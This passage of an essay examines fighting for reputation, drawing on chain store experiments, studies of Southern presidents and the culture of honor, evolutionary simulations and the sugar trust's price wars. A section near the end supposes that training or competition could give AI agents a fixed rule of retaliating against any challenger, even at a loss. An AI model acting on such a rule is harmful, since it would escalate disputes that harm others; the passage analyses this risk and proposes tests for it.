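A rise of 2.5 percentage points is small enough that most concessions will not be followed by a new war. A government can still have good reason to worry about it. Suppose a country has 20 excluded groups and that autonomy for one more would raise the risk of war with each of them by 2.5 points. Any particular group will probably stay quiet, yet the government should expect half a war more in the first year than if it had refused. With four excluded groups, the average in Bormann and Savun's data, the expected increase is only a tenth of a war. (The figure for 20 groups is probably too high, because they also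 found that each group is less likely to rebel in countries with many groups.)

Governments also choose when to concede. If they concede mostly where they expect no imitators, and fight where they expect some, then most concessions on record will be harmless. In the chain store model, an incumbent with a long series ahead never concedes to an early challenger, so nobody sees the rush of challengers it is trying to prevent. Forsberg's result is therefore compatible with governments avoiding further rebellions by refusing to concede when they fear them.

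But if a spread of rebellions supports the theory and the absence of one is also compatible with it, then what happens after concessions is weak evidence either way. The better test is whether governments refuse more often when more challengers are waiting. Walter ran this test in 2006, but her result disappeared when other researchers corrected the data.

### Students in the role of the chain store

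In a laboratory, an experimenter can change the number of challengers and keep everything else the same. In *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, Tingley and Walter (2011) give this as a reason for moving from studying countries to studying students. They say it is impossible to find two real situations that differ only in how many times the game will be played.

They built on a chain store experiment in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing* (Jung, Kagel and Levin, 1994), in which an incumbent met eight different challengers in turn. A normal incumbent earned 300 points if a challenger stayed out, 160 if it gave way to one who entered, and 70 if it fought. It earned 90 points less by fighting than by giving way, but 140 more from each later challenger who stayed out than from one it gave way to. Tough incumbents had different payoffs that made fighting their best choice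 every time.

Normal incumbents often fought early challengers, even in sessions where the experimenters had not planted any tough incumbents. Selten's backward induction should apply in those sessions if everybody reasons perfectly and knows that everybody else does. Players may have suspected that some people would refuse to give way whatever the payoffs, or they may not have reasoned back from the last challenger at all, and the high rates of fighting fit both explanations.

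The details did not match Kreps and Wilson's model closely. Half of the inexperienced normal incumbents who had not yet given way still fought the seventh challenger, when only one more remained to deter. Bruttel and Glöckner (2017) also object that the players had too few options for the results to say much about real markets. The objection is fair for predatory pricing, but it matters less here, because the question is whether people will accept losses for a reputation at all.

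Jung and colleagues used eight challengers. Tingley and Walter used the same payoffs but ran some sessions with eight challengers and others with four, with different players in each. The players, recruited at Princeton University, knew from the start how many challengers each incumbent would face. Challengers knew that each incumbent had a one-third chance of being tough, and they saw how that incumbent had responded to every earlier challenge. The instructions contained no words like "fight" and referred to players only as first movers and second movers. Incumbents had to state how they would respond to a challenge before learning whether there was one, so the experimenters could measure readiness to fight even when no fight took place. Each session repeated the whole series four times. In a follow-up with new players, each incumbent faced just one challenger.

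| Number of challengers | What the model predicts for normal incumbents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never fight | Chose to fight 8 percent of the time |
| 4 | Fight some of the time from the start | Mostly gave way to the first, fought more against the middle ones, gave way to the last |
| 8 | Always fight the first three, then only some of the time | Much the same as with four, but gave way to the first even more often |

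The model predicted that normal incumbents would fight early challengers more often in a series of eight challengers than in a series of four. But against the first challenger, they fought less often in the series of eight, a difference of 24 percent. Challengers also behaved much the same in both versions. In the series of four, over 80 percent of them entered in the first period, although Tingley and Walter calculated from the model that only about 36 percent should. That figure follows from the payoffs, which imply that an indifferent challenger should stay out with probability 90/140, or about 64 percent. In the series of eight, none of the first three challengers should have entered against an incumbent that had never given way, but most first challengers did.

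Going from one challenger to four made much more difference than going from four to eight. Almost no normal incumbents were willing to fight a single challenger, but many were willing when there were four or eight, at least until the last one. Players may think about the future more roughly than the model assumes, mainly considering whether any more disputes will follow.

### The players who never fought

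Fighting early was profitable for normal incumbents. Those who fought in the first period earned less in that period but more in later ones, in both the short and the long series, because challengers entered more often against incumbents who had backed down. With these payoffs, an incumbent who fought one challenger gained overall if this deterred just one later challenger.

Even so, nearly half of the players in this role never tried to build a reputation. Players tended either to fight regularly or to give way regularly. In a questionnaire afterwards, those who gave way explained that they thought they were maximizing their earnings, and none of their reasons had to do with being modest or peaceful. One advised future players to "Pick whatever option gives you 160 every time." That is the best choice in any single period, but the player overlooked the 300 points an incumbent gets when a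 challenger stays away.

Over the four repetitions, incumbents grew more ready to fight early challengers, and one wrote that the advantage of doing so "took a while to figure out". Even at the end, though, incumbents in the series of eight gave way to the first challenger about half the time. Andrew Kleit's informal report in Classroom Expernomics (1995), a teaching newsletter, describes similar learning among economics students to whom he taught the game. In the first round, his normal incumbents almost always gave way. By the second, about half of the students had realized that this invited further challenges, and by the third most had worked out the whole argument.

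Other players fought too long, often until the second-to-last challenger. Tingley and Walter suggest that this mistake lost players little and was therefore hard to notice, or that some players never understood the game. They also consider that some may have enjoyed being known as strong, which would be an honor motive. One player recommended fighting three times and then giving way, because "At the fourth period no one's going to see the results of your action." Either a proud person or someone who only wanted the points might give this advice.

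Whether the same rival comes back also seems to matter. *Information value and externalities in reputation building* (Bolton, Ockenfels and Ebeling, 2011) compared incumbents who faced one lasting rival with those who faced a series of strangers. Standard theory predicts the same reputation building in both cases, but the lasting rivals challenged significantly more often. A likely reason is that a lasting rival can use what it learns from a challenge, whereas a stranger risks a challenge for information that helps only others. Separatist movements are lasting rivals too. The average one in Sambanis and colleagues' list was active for 30 years, so a government with a single separatist movement may still face a long series of disputes.

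### What experiments on people can establish

Players fought far less when only one challenger remained, which is the best evidence in this case for the strategic explanation. Players who simply hated to give way should have fought in the one-challenger game too, but only 8 percent of choices there were to fight. Also, 90 points were worth only four and a half cents, and the neutral wording gave players little to feel insulted about.

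The comparison is imperfect because removing the later challengers also removes the onlookers, and with them the shame of backing down in public. Comparing four challengers with eight avoids most of this problem, since both series have onlookers, but fighting didn't increase with the larger number. Learning is better evidence of calculation, because practice at a points game improves players' understanding of the payoffs and doesn't obviously increase their pride.

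Every player in these experiments had human feelings, whether they faced one challenger or eight, so when fighting changes with the number of challengers, that number must be at least part of the cause. But the number could affect fighting through those feelings. Some people may accept a loss now for later gains only if standing firm gives them a little satisfaction. Experiments on people can't rule this out, but the chain store model shows that a perfectly calculating incumbent doesn't need that satisfaction to accept such a loss.

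Many of the Princeton players who gave way did so because they looked only one period ahead, and they lost points as a result. An AI agent that plans better would be less likely to make that mistake, so with the same payoffs it might fight early challengers more often than the students did.

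## American presidents raised in and outside the South

An experimenter can decide how many challengers a player faces, but not how proud the player is. To see what pride adds, we need to compare people with different dispositions in the same position. US presidents allow a rough version of this comparison, because about a third of them grew up in the South, with its culture of honor. In *Honor and War*, Dafoe and Caughey (2016) compared the military disputes of these presidents with those of the others. Disputes under Southerners were twice as likely to involve the use of force, lasted twice as long on average, and were three times as likely to end in an American victory.

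### Why the South

Where a president grew up can stand in for his pride, which we can't measure after his death, and his upbringing came decades before any dispute he faced in office. The evidence that upbringing matters comes largely from the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett. Dafoe reviews their work in his dissertation, which also contains an earlier version of the study. In surveys, white Southerners endorsed violence more than other Americans did, but only when honor was at stake. In experiments, insults upset Southerners more, and they more often believed that an insult had made them look weak.

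Southern politicians didn't welcome every war. People who hate backing down have good reason to be careful about what they start, and Senator Richard Russell of Georgia was wary of getting involved in Vietnam because he thought the country couldn't turn back once it had committed itself. When the war was under way, the South's leaders in Congress became the firmest opponents of withdrawal.

Dafoe and Caughey modeled honor as an added reason not to back down once a dispute has put a leader's reputation at stake. If Southern presidents have this added reason, they should use force more often in disputes, stay in them longer and win more often. The model also predicts more deaths, but there was too little data to test this.

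### The comparison

In a militarized dispute, one state threatens, displays or uses military force against another. The dissertation covers 192 disputes from 1816 to 2001, each between the United States and one other country. Of these, 64 began under 11 Southern presidents and 128 under 23 others. The published article extends the period to 2010 and includes 215 such disputes, according to ScienceBlog's *U.S. presidents from the South more likely to use force*.

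A president counts as Southern if he was born and raised in the South, or if he was either born or raised there and made his political career there before becoming president. The 11 Southern presidents are Madison, Monroe, Jackson, Tyler, Polk, Andrew Johnson, Wilson, Lyndon Johnson, Carter, Clinton and George W. Bush.

Twenty disputes handled stubbornly by one stubborn president are closer to one piece of evidence than to 20. Dafoe and Caughey therefore used a permutation test that kept each president's disputes together. They repeatedly shuffled the labels "Southern" and "non-Southern" at random among the 34 presidents and recomputed the difference between the two groups. If a Southern upbringing made no difference, the gap under the real labels should not be unusually large compared with the gaps under the random ones.

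| Measure | Disputes under Southerners, compared with the rest | Share of shuffles that fit the theory at least as well |
|---|---|---|
| Use of force by the United States | Nearly twice as likely | 3.2 percent |
| Length | Almost twice as long | 8.3 percent |
| American victory | Nearly three times as likely | 4.5 percent |

When they combined the three measures into a single test, only 3 percent of the shuffles did as well as the real labels.

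This test can't rule out that Southerners happened to govern in more dangerous times. So Dafoe and Caughey also matched each Southerner with a non-Southerner who took office in similar conditions, judged by the date, the Cold War, and the country's power and recent wars and disputes. They then added controls in stages for party, length of time in office, the state of the economy, control of Congress and military service. They also varied the sample, the statistical measure and the classification of two borderline cases, Harry Truman and George W. Bush, for a total of 96 versions of the analysis.

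The results are mostly in the same direction, but the evidence is not overwhelming. Across the 96 versions, the median share of shuffles that did as well as the real labels was 6.7 percent, so at least half of the versions do not meet the conventional 5 percent threshold. For disputes with a single opponent, the share ranged from 1.5 to 15.3 percent.

Matching also shrinks an already small sample. With the fullest set of controls, the 11 Southerners are matched with only seven different non-Southerners. Martin Van Buren is the match for Madison, Monroe and Polk, and Kennedy is the match for both Lyndon Johnson and Carter. One or two unusual presidents could therefore strongly affect the result.

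### Other differences between the presidents

Foreign policy seldom decides presidential elections, and three of the Southerners (Tyler and both Johnsons) took office only because their predecessors died. This makes it less likely that the pattern arises because voters choose Southerners when they expect trouble abroad.

Neither racism nor party seems to explain the difference. Racism might have led Southern presidents to underestimate non-white opponents and be quicker to fight them, but opponents outside Europe, Canada and Australia made up a slightly larger share of the disputes under non-Southerners. Matching presidents by party gave similar results.

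Southerners may also like fighting more, or mind its harms less. Dafoe and Caughey reply that presidents with those attitudes should get into more disputes, but both groups averaged about 1.6 a year. This reply is weaker than it looks, because foreign governments might avoid quarrels with a president known to like fighting.

Dafoe also cites a contrary finding from a 2008 working paper by Joshi. Joshi looked only at disputes in which another country had targeted the United States, because in those someone had "insulted" the country. He found no difference in how far Southern and non-Southern presidents escalated. If wounded pride were the main cause, we would expect the difference to be largest in these disputes.

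Dafoe and Caughey illustrate their argument with Kennedy and Johnson, two Democrats who faced many of the same problems. As Chicago Policy Review's *Lyndon B. Johnson and John F. Kennedy* summarizes the comparison, Kennedy avoided a potentially catastrophic confrontation over Cuba and stayed out of Laos, while Johnson intervened in the Dominican Republic and sent a huge force to Vietnam. Johnson explained his tougher line toward the Soviet Union by recalling that when a rattlesnake reared up at a boy in Texas, he had to "chop its head off". This is an odd illustration of honor, because killing a snake removes a danger but doesn't build a reputation. Johnson's view of Vietnam is a better one, since he saw the war as a test of his own manliness as well as the nation's honor. One historian argues that Kennedy would not have escalated the war, partly because he did not see it that way, but Kennedy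 died before he could face the decision Johnson made in 1965.

### Pride or expectations about later disputes

Even if a Southern upbringing causes the difference, pride may not be the reason. A president who expects firmness to help him in later disputes (a large *r*) would behave much like one who values firmness for its own sake (a large *h*).

The study can't separate an honor motive from other reasons for refusing to give way. Its model requires only that giving way be worse for Southerners, and Dafoe and Caughey list several reasons why it might be. Southerners may value honor for itself, but they may also have reasons other than honor, such as different beliefs about what their actions signal, different rules of thumb or different political pressures at home.

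A difference in beliefs could explain some of the evidence on Southern opinion just as well as a difference in concern for honor. Dafoe cites a 1965 study in which Southerners tended to think that the country should "lick" its opponents in war so that others "will know what to expect from us and act accordingly". The chain store would fight its first challenger for the same reason, to deter later ones.

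Reasoning about reputation was also common in Washington, whatever the president's upbringing. *What American Credibility Myth?* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2016) describes a 1965 Defense Department memo in which protecting America's reputation made up 70 percent of the justification for staying in Vietnam. Johnson could have escalated to protect that reputation without any concern for his manliness.

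Looking at presidents' last months in office, when they have few disputes left to face, could help separate pride from calculation. If Southerners still fought more then, pride would be the more likely explanation. But a president may care about the disputes his successors will face, so this test would leave some doubt.

Personality scores measure a president's disposition more directly than birthplace does. Rozsa (2022), in *Narcissistic presidents get us into longer wars, according to a new study*, reports that presidents who scored higher on narcissism were more likely to lead the country into long conflicts. A narcissist's need for admiration is not quite the same as a concern for honor, but the finding suggests that temperament affects how long leaders fight.

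### Does the disposition pay?

The Southerners' higher rate of victory suggests that a leader with a strong honor motive may win disputes that a calmer leader would drop. Only four of the 192 disputes ended in an American defeat, one under a Southerner and three under other presidents, or about 2 percent of each group's disputes. So Southerners won more often mainly because a smaller share of their disputes ended in a draw. This is what we would expect if opponents gave in once they saw that the president would not.

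The victories came with longer and more violent disputes, and the figures don't show whether they were worth what the United States lost in winning them. The scoring also counts a dispute as a draw if it outlasts the president who entered it, so a later defeat never counts against him. The defeat in Vietnam, for example, would not count against Johnson because it came six years after he left office.

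The United States was also stronger than many of its opponents. A weak state that refuses to back down may only lose more heavily.

### Wars for standing and revenge

In *The Past and Future of War*, Lebow writes that weak states that were once great powers, and have lost territory and standing, often attack a great power in revenge and almost always lose. He gives the Ottoman attacks on Russia in the nineteenth century as an example. Calculating governments probably would not start such wars. Lebow also argues that leaders who seek honor take greater risks, and that anger at a slight makes them dismiss anyone who warns them. On his account, the desire for honor gives leaders a reason to fight and also distorts their judgment of what they could lose.

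Lebow based his claims on a list of interstate wars since 1648 that involved a great or rising power and caused more than 1,000 deaths. For each war he identified the states that started it and classified their motives as security, material interest, standing, revenge or other. The earlier figure of 73 out of 94 wars fought mainly for standing or revenge comes from his book *Why Nations Fight* (2010).

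Lebow ran no tests of statistical significance, arguing that his list includes all the relevant wars. A reviewer in Strategic Studies Quarterly found this debatable. The coding of motives seems a bigger problem, because it depends on a historian's judgment of what leaders wanted, and the category "standing" doesn't separate pride from practical reasons.

Much of the behavior Lebow describes looks calculated. Rising powers seldom attack strong states. They prefer weak states, which let them demonstrate military prowess easily, or declining great powers, whose defeat looks more impressive. Lebow expects wars among leading powers to become much rarer because ideas have changed and war no longer serves the motives behind it, including the desire for standing. If states stop fighting for standing when war stops providing it, they are responding to incentives, even if they want standing for its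 own sake.

### Do opponents learn from past conduct?

Fighting for reputation makes sense only if others draw conclusions from the fight. The political scientists Jonathan Mercer, in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), and Daryl Press, in *Calculating Credibility* (2005), argued that observers learn less from past conduct than leaders fear. Press thought leaders in a crisis judge an opponent's threats mainly by its current power and interests. Mercer's argument was psychological, and Dafoe and colleagues quote him as writing that people "assimilate evidence to fit their beliefs" as well as revising their beliefs to fit the evidence. A government that already thinks the United States is tough might attribute an American retreat to special circumstances.

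If Mercer and Press are right, *r* is often close to zero and much fighting for reputation is a mistake. South Korea, for instance, would have learned very little from the *Mayaguez* attack about whether the United States would defend it. But an agent with no honor motive would make the same mistake if it overestimated how much others learn from its conduct.

Dafoe and colleagues reply to Mercer that perfectly rational observers also interpret evidence in light of their existing beliefs. Someone confident that the United States is tough should change their mind only slightly after one retreat, and may still change it completely after several. This does weaken the chain store model's case for fighting over any single dispute, which is that one retreat destroys a reputation.

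*Reputations for Resolve and Higher-Order Beliefs in Crisis Bargaining* offers a reply to Press. Its survey experiment found that both states and individual leaders can develop strong reputations for resolve. However, people reading about an imaginary crisis may give past conduct more weight than a government assessing real troops would, so the experiment doesn't settle how large *r* is in practice.

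The high rate of victory under Southern presidents also doesn't show whether reputation helped them win, because an opponent can discover during a dispute that a president won't back down, without knowing anything about his earlier disputes.

### The non-Southern presidents

Dafoe and Caughey's results are reasonable evidence that a leader's disposition affects how much he fights in a given office. The evidence would be stronger with more presidents, and the disposition may include beliefs about later disputes as well as pride.

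But the study compares leaders who care a great deal about their reputation with leaders who care somewhat less. The second group includes Gerald Ford, who ordered the *Mayaguez* attack. Dafoe notes that the non-Southern presidents also seem to have placed a high value on reputation, and concludes that the full effect of reputation is probably larger than the difference between the two groups. None of these presidents lacked pride altogether, so the study can't show whether an agent without any would fight.

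## Herders and the honor code: feelings that do the work of a threat

In *Culture of Honor* (1996), Nisbett and Cohen tried to explain why the South had a culture of honor, a question the study of Southern presidents did not address. They traced the code to the fact that many early Southern settlers made their living by herding animals in places with little law. If they are right, the strategic structure came first and the pride grew out of it.

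### Property that can walk away

Herders are more exposed to theft than farmers because a thief can drive away cattle in a night but can't carry off land. Cao, Enke and colleagues (2025), in *Herding, Armed Conflict, and a Culture of Honor*, add that herds graze on open pasture, which makes theft easier. They quote Nisbett and Cohen's claim that an aggressive stance is "useful in announcing a herder's determination to defend his animals". An owner who can't watch every animal or call a sheriff benefits if thieves expect him to come after them.

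The herder's position is much like the chain store's. He faces many possible thieves, his neighbors hear how he dealt with the last one, and nobody knows quite how far he would go. Insults matter because they serve as tests. If he lets an insult pass, his neighbors may conclude that he would let a theft pass too. Uskul, Cross and colleagues (2019) give the same account of why men in such places needed to be known for quick retaliation, and note that early researchers described cultures of honor around the Mediterranean as well as in the American South.

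The South's settlers came largely from the lawless border country of Britain, where people lived by herding. The law on the Southern frontier was weak, corrupt or too far away to help, and according to a North Carolina proverb, every man should be sheriff on his own hearth. Modern homicide figures fit the account fairly well. White men in the South kill more often than white men in the North in arguments and other conflicts, but not during robberies or burglaries. If Southerners were simply more violent, we would expect them to kill more often in those crimes too.

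### An insult in a Michigan hallway

For *Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor*, Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues (1996) staged insults to see how people react to them, which homicide figures can't show. They recruited white male students at the University of Michigan who had grown up in the North or the South. Each student had to walk down a narrow hallway to hand in a form. A man working for the experimenters bumped into some students with his shoulder, called them an "asshole" and disappeared through a door. The others were not insulted.

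The three experiments had 83, 173 and 148 students. In the first, the students wrote an ending to a story in which a man named Larry keeps making passes at another man's fiancée. In the second, they gave saliva samples before and after the walk, which the researchers tested for cortisol, a hormone that rises with stress, and testosterone, which rises before contests for dominance. In the third, a second man, 6 feet 3 inches tall and weighing 250 pounds, walked down the middle of the hallway, which was too narrow for two, and estimated how close the student came before stepping aside.

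| Measure | Southerners, insulted | Southerners, not insulted | Northerners, insulted | Northerners, not insulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ended the story with injury or a threat of it | 75% | 20% | 41% | 55% |
| Rise in cortisol | 79% | 42% | 33% | 39% |
| Rise in testosterone | 12% | 4% | 6% | 4% |
| Distance at which the student gave way | 37 inches | 108 inches | 59 inches | 75 inches |

The insult changed the Southerners a great deal and the Northerners very little. Southerners who were not insulted were, if anything, more polite, and stepped aside sooner than any other group. The hallway result is the strongest statistically. The hormone results are weaker because individuals varied greatly and the differences were barely statistically significant.

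Several other measures showed no effect. The insult did not make Southerners see more anger in photographs of faces, expect more fights in ambiguous stories, or volunteer for stronger electric shocks in what the experimenter called a test of toughness. (Nobody received a shock.) Cohen and colleagues conclude that an insult prepares Southerners for further challenges without making them hostile in general. That seems a fair reading, although they had not predicted all of these results.

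In the second and third experiments, some students were insulted in front of two witnesses and others in private. Cohen and colleagues expected witnesses to strengthen the reaction, but the witnesses made no reliable difference to the students' hormones or behavior. They did affect what the students believed about their reputation. Southerners insulted in front of a witness guessed that he would rate their manliness at 3.05 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.48 for Southerners insulted in private or not at all. Their ratings of themselves did not change.

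Cohen and colleagues call the missing audience effect strange, and suspect that the witnesses mattered too little to the students, who would never see them again. This is plausible, but the same fact makes the students' reaction hard to explain as calculation. A student who had been insulted in private had no reason to think the large man coming toward him knew about it, and could expect no later benefit from holding his ground. In the notation used earlier, *r* was close to zero and the Southerners still became more willing to risk a collision, which looks like an honor motive.

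The experiments have limits. Southerners were a minority at Michigan, which might have made them more sensitive to insults there. They may also have been less used to rudeness, so the insult shocked them more. Cohen and colleagues admit that their data can't separate this explanation from a difference in how people think a man should respond to an insult.

### Why it can pay to lose one's temper

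Several economists have argued that anger that brings no later benefit is useful for exactly that reason. A threat works only if the other side believes it, and a threat that would hurt the person who carried it out is hard to believe. Schelling saw that losing control can solve this problem. In an example from *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017), a seller whose rage will make him walk out over a low offer may get a better price than a calm seller, who would obviously take the money in the end. This idea is often called the rationality of irrationality.

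Schelling was writing about tactics, and Jack Hirshleifer's *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987) applied his point to emotions. Robert Frank's *Passions Within Reason* (1988) argued that natural selection gave people rage, love and sympathy partly because these feelings commit them to actions they would otherwise avoid.

Suppose a thief is thinking of stealing a sheep worth 5. If the owner chases him, the owner gets the sheep back but loses 8 through injury and wasted time, and the thief ends up 10 worse off than if he had stayed at home. An owner who cares only about these amounts won't give chase, because he would lose 8 to recover 5. The thief can work this out, so he takes the sheep.

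Now suppose theft makes the owner so angry that hitting back is worth another 4 to him. Since 5 + 4 is more than 8, he will give chase. A thief who can see this leaves him alone, so the owner keeps his sheep without a fight, even though giving chase would leave him materially worse off than letting the sheep go.

The advantage depends on three conditions. First, thieves must be able to see the anger. If they can't tell the two owners apart, they will rob both or neither. If they rob both, the angry owner loses 8 each time, while the calm one loses 5.

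The anger must also be hard to fake. If calm owners can scowl as convincingly as angry ones, a thief has to guess how many scowling owners would really fight. With these numbers, a thief gains on average by stealing if fewer than a third of them would. That third is 5/(10 + 5), from the same break-even formula, *k*/(*c* + *k*), that the chain store's challengers used.

Finally, anger must save the owner more than it loses. Some thieves are drunk or desperate and will come anyway. The angry owner loses 8 to each of these, while the calm owner loses 5 to every thief, so the angry owner does better if fewer than five-eighths of thieves come anyway. An owner angry enough to give chase even at a loss of 50 does better than the calm owner only if more than nine out of ten thieves stay away.

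Some experimental evidence suggests that anger makes threats more believable. In *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions*, one player proposed how to divide some money, and the other could accept or refuse, in which case both got nothing. Before making an offer, the proposer saw a written demand and a short film of the other player's face. Proposers offered more to an angry face than to a neutral one when the demand was for 70 percent, but the face made no difference when the demand was for half, presumably because people already believe that others will refuse less than half.

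The stakes were only a dollar, and Reed and DeScioli explain that the angry player was an actress the researchers had trained to look angry. So the experiment supports the claim that people take an angry face as a sign of commitment, but not the claim that anger is hard to fake. There is better evidence of this kind for smiles, since in another of their experiments players who smiled more before a game were more likely to cooperate in it.

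*Credible Threats* (2025) develops a formal theory of how emotions and beliefs together give spoken threats an influence they shouldn't have under standard economic analysis.

Reed and DeScioli also argue that emotions depend on what a person stands to gain and lose, so a starving hunter, for example, feels less fear of dangerous prey. If anger works the same way, the commitment theory has a problem, because a thief could make the chase more dangerous and expect the owner to calm down. Anger commits a person to retaliating only to the extent that it *doesn't* depend on what he would lose by it.

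### How an honor code can spread

If anger protects people's property, people prone to anger will prosper, and others may copy them. Andrzej Nowak, Michele Gelfand and colleagues tested this reasoning with a computer model in *The Evolutionary Basis of Honor Cultures* (2016). The model has four kinds of agent, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Research From Psychological Science*. Aggressive agents attack others they think are weaker. Honor agents always fight back. Rational agents fight back if they think they are stronger and otherwise surrender. Interest agents call the police.

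The model has about 10,000 agents, initially split equally among the four kinds. Every agent has a strength hidden from the others and a reputation they can see. Fights drain strength from both sides, especially the loser. Standing up to an attacker improves an agent's reputation even if the agent loses. Surrendering damages its reputation, and calling the police damages it more. Agents whose strength falls too low die and are replaced. Each new agent usually copies the strategy of one of the dead agent's contacts, so strategies spread if the agents using them survive.

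Nowak and colleagues ran 55,000 simulations, varying how often the police came when called and how much strength an agent needed to survive. Honor agents did well where the police seldom came, and became rare once the police came more than half the time. With weak policing, the population cycled. Aggressive agents multiplied first, then honor agents spread and nearly wiped them out. Rational agents then replaced the honor agents, because they surrender when they expect to lose and so avoid many damaging fights. With few honor agents left, the aggressive agents returned.

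In a further run without honor agents, aggressive agents took over wherever the police were weak. In another, Nowak and colleagues fixed every honor agent's reputation at its starting level, so that fighting back could not improve it, and honor agents almost disappeared under weak policing. So in this model, a willingness to fight at a loss survives because other agents know about it.

This supports the herding account's general logic, but the result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. In the model, a brave loser gains reputation and a person who calls the police loses it. The rational agents are also very shortsighted, because they compare their strength with the attacker's and ignore how surrender will affect what others expect. Selten's chain store would do better if it faced a long series of towns and its rivals were slightly unsure of its type. The model therefore shows that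 a fixed rule of fighting back can beat a calculation about the present fight, but not that it can beat one that includes later fights.

*The Importance of Being Unearnest*, by Hernandez, Cohen and colleagues, models a different population, with committed retaliators and opportunists. The retaliators cooperate with others and punish anyone who cheats them. The opportunists cheat when they can, cooperate just enough to escape punishment, and never retaliate. The opportunists' presence helped the retaliators spread. This makes sense because an opportunist gives a retaliator enough to avoid trouble, while two retaliators can end up in a long and damaging feud. Being stubborn is therefore an advantage among calculating agents that give way to avoid losses.

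### The code without the herds

In Nowak and colleagues' model, effective policing nearly eliminates honor. But the Southern students at Michigan still reacted, though they came from well-off families (with a median income above $90,000 in the third experiment) and had no animals to protect. This suggests that honor is not only a response to herding and weak law, since it should then have faded as these disappeared.

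*Observing the Southern US Culture of Honor Using Large-Scale Social Media Analysis* (Kim and Guerzhoy, 2024) found a similar though smaller difference in online arguments. When Southerners on a Reddit debating forum replied to a personal attack, they attacked back 25.3 percent of the time on average, compared with 20.6 percent for other Americans. Southerners were hardly more likely to start the insults and no more likely to reply to them. The researchers could assign a region to only about 3 percent of the forum's users, and they relied on the locations on matching X (formerly Twitter) profiles, so some of those users may be in the wrong group.

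Cao and colleagues found the pattern worldwide. They used anthropological records to estimate how much 1,127 ethnic groups relied on herding before industrialization, and linked these groups to people living today. Within the same country, areas where descendants of herders live have more armed conflict. In a global survey, people in regions with a stronger herding tradition were more willing to take revenge and to punish unfair behavior.

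Almost all the extra conflict follows an earlier incident. It is strongest in the first few days and fades to nothing over some weeks. Without earlier fighting, a herding tradition makes no difference to the chance of conflict. Cao and colleagues consider this compatible with deterrence, since a fearsome reputation should put off attackers. But if the reputation works, we might expect fewer first attacks on herders' descendants, unless they also have more enemies or more to steal. The data give much better evidence that these groups retaliate than that retaliation protects them.

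The strongest evidence against a purely structural explanation is that the disposition seems to outlast the conditions that made it useful. Cohen and colleagues suggest that it has become "functionally autonomous", meaning that families, friends and institutions now keep the code going without the original reason for it. In surveys, white Southern men were more likely to look down on a man who failed to fight after an insult. In 1934, one observer claimed that juries in much of the South would not convict a killer who had been insulted and had warned his victim.

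Under norms like these, a man whose friends will despise him for ignoring an insult has a practical reason to respond, even if nobody wants to steal his cattle. Everyone may then follow the code because everyone else expects it. This could account for a good deal of Southern violence, and perhaps for the online arguments, since forum users have fixed names and others read their posts. It doesn't easily explain the Michigan students who were insulted in private by a stranger, hundreds of miles from home, and who seem to have brought the disposition with them.

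Not everyone accepts that herding was the original cause. The South was also hotter and poorer than the North and had a history of slavery, and Cohen and colleagues concede that there is evidence for all of these explanations. Honor codes also exist without herds, for instance in some American inner cities. Nowak and colleagues' model contains no herds either, only aggressors and unreliable police. Herds may be one example of property that people have to defend themselves when legal protection is lacking.

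Cao and colleagues found a more specific correlation between revenge and herding, but vengeful peoples might have been more inclined to take up herding. This is less likely because the land's suitability for herding predicts well which groups relied on it. Even if weak law turns out to matter more than herding, the honor code would still have come from people's situation.

### Agents that plan and agents that form habits

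This history suggests that an AI agent able to reason about later disputes may not need anything like anger. The calm owner in the example gave up his sheep because only one theft was at stake. If he expects more thieves, a chase that leaves him 3 worse off is worthwhile if it prevents even one later theft, which would have left him 5 worse off. Anger adds something only where this reasoning fails, such as when no more thieves are coming, when nobody will hear about the chase, or when thieves are sure he won't think it worth the trouble.

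Anger also helps people who don't think ahead, like many of the Princeton students in the chain store experiment. An AI agent that plans well doesn't need that help, because it could retaliate when doing so benefits it and stop when it no longer does.

But training might give an AI agent a fixed readiness to retaliate, much as herding societies may have acquired one over generations. Reinforcement learning, a common training method, makes rewarded behavior more likely. Suppose a developer trains an agent on long series of disputes in which early retaliation deters later challengers. The agent might learn to estimate how many disputes are still to come and act accordingly, or it might learn the simpler rule of retaliating whenever someone challenges it. If nearly every dispute in training has others after it, the two rules earn almost the same reward, so training barely favors either one.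 This is plausible because simple pricing programs have learned by trial and error to punish rivals that undercut them.

After training, the two agents would behave differently in a single dispute over a trivial stake with a stranger they will never meet again. The planning agent would give way, while the agent with the fixed rule would fight, like the insulted Southerner in the hallway. It would be as stubborn an opponent as a proud man, even if it felt nothing.

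Competition between agents could have the same effect without anyone intending it. If users keep the agents that win the most concessions and replace the rest with copies of them, stubborn agents will spread as honor agents do in Nowak and colleagues' model, at least while many others are willing to give in.

To check whether an agent follows a fixed rule of retaliating, a developer could test it in disputes that it knows are the last or that nobody else will learn about. Including many such disputes in training would also make the rule less rewarding. The difference matters when choosing a remedy, because better enforcement of agreements would give a planning agent less reason to fight, but an agent with a fixed rule might keep retaliating until someone retrained it.

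## Companies and pricing programs that punish rivals

A company has no pride of its own, although the people who run it do. It deals with many rivals and employees in public view, much like the chain store in the model. When a company fights at a loss to influence later disputes, its managers' feelings may still be the cause. Pricing programs remove that cause because no manager decides how they respond to each price cut.

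### The sugar trust's price wars

In December 1887, 18 American sugar refiners combined into the Sugar Trust, which later became the American Sugar Refining Company. The price of refined sugar rose 16 percent, which attracted new refineries. *Predation and its rate of return* (Genesove and Mullin, 2006) studies how the trust treated the newcomers up to 1914.

The trust fought two price wars. The first began when Claus Spreckels opened a large refinery in Philadelphia in December 1889, and lasted about two years. The second followed the arrival of two more large refineries in 1898, one owned by the coffee roaster Arbuckle Brothers and the other by Claus Doscher, and ended in 1900. In both wars, refined sugar sold below cost for weeks at a time. Refining was so simple that Genesove and Mullin could calculate its cost fairly precisely, at about 26 cents per hundred pounds on top of the price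 of the raw sugar.

They estimate that the second war cost the trust about $21 million in profits. In return, its president, Henry Havemeyer, got control of three rival refineries, including Doscher's, for about $424,000 a year. If the owners had expected peace, they would have wanted at least the profits they could expect from it, between $1.36 million and $4.5 million a year. Paying less than that gave the trust an annual return of between 4.4 and 19.3 percent on the profits it gave up. The war may also have discouraged newcomers, since independent capacity grew only a little more than half as fast afterwards.

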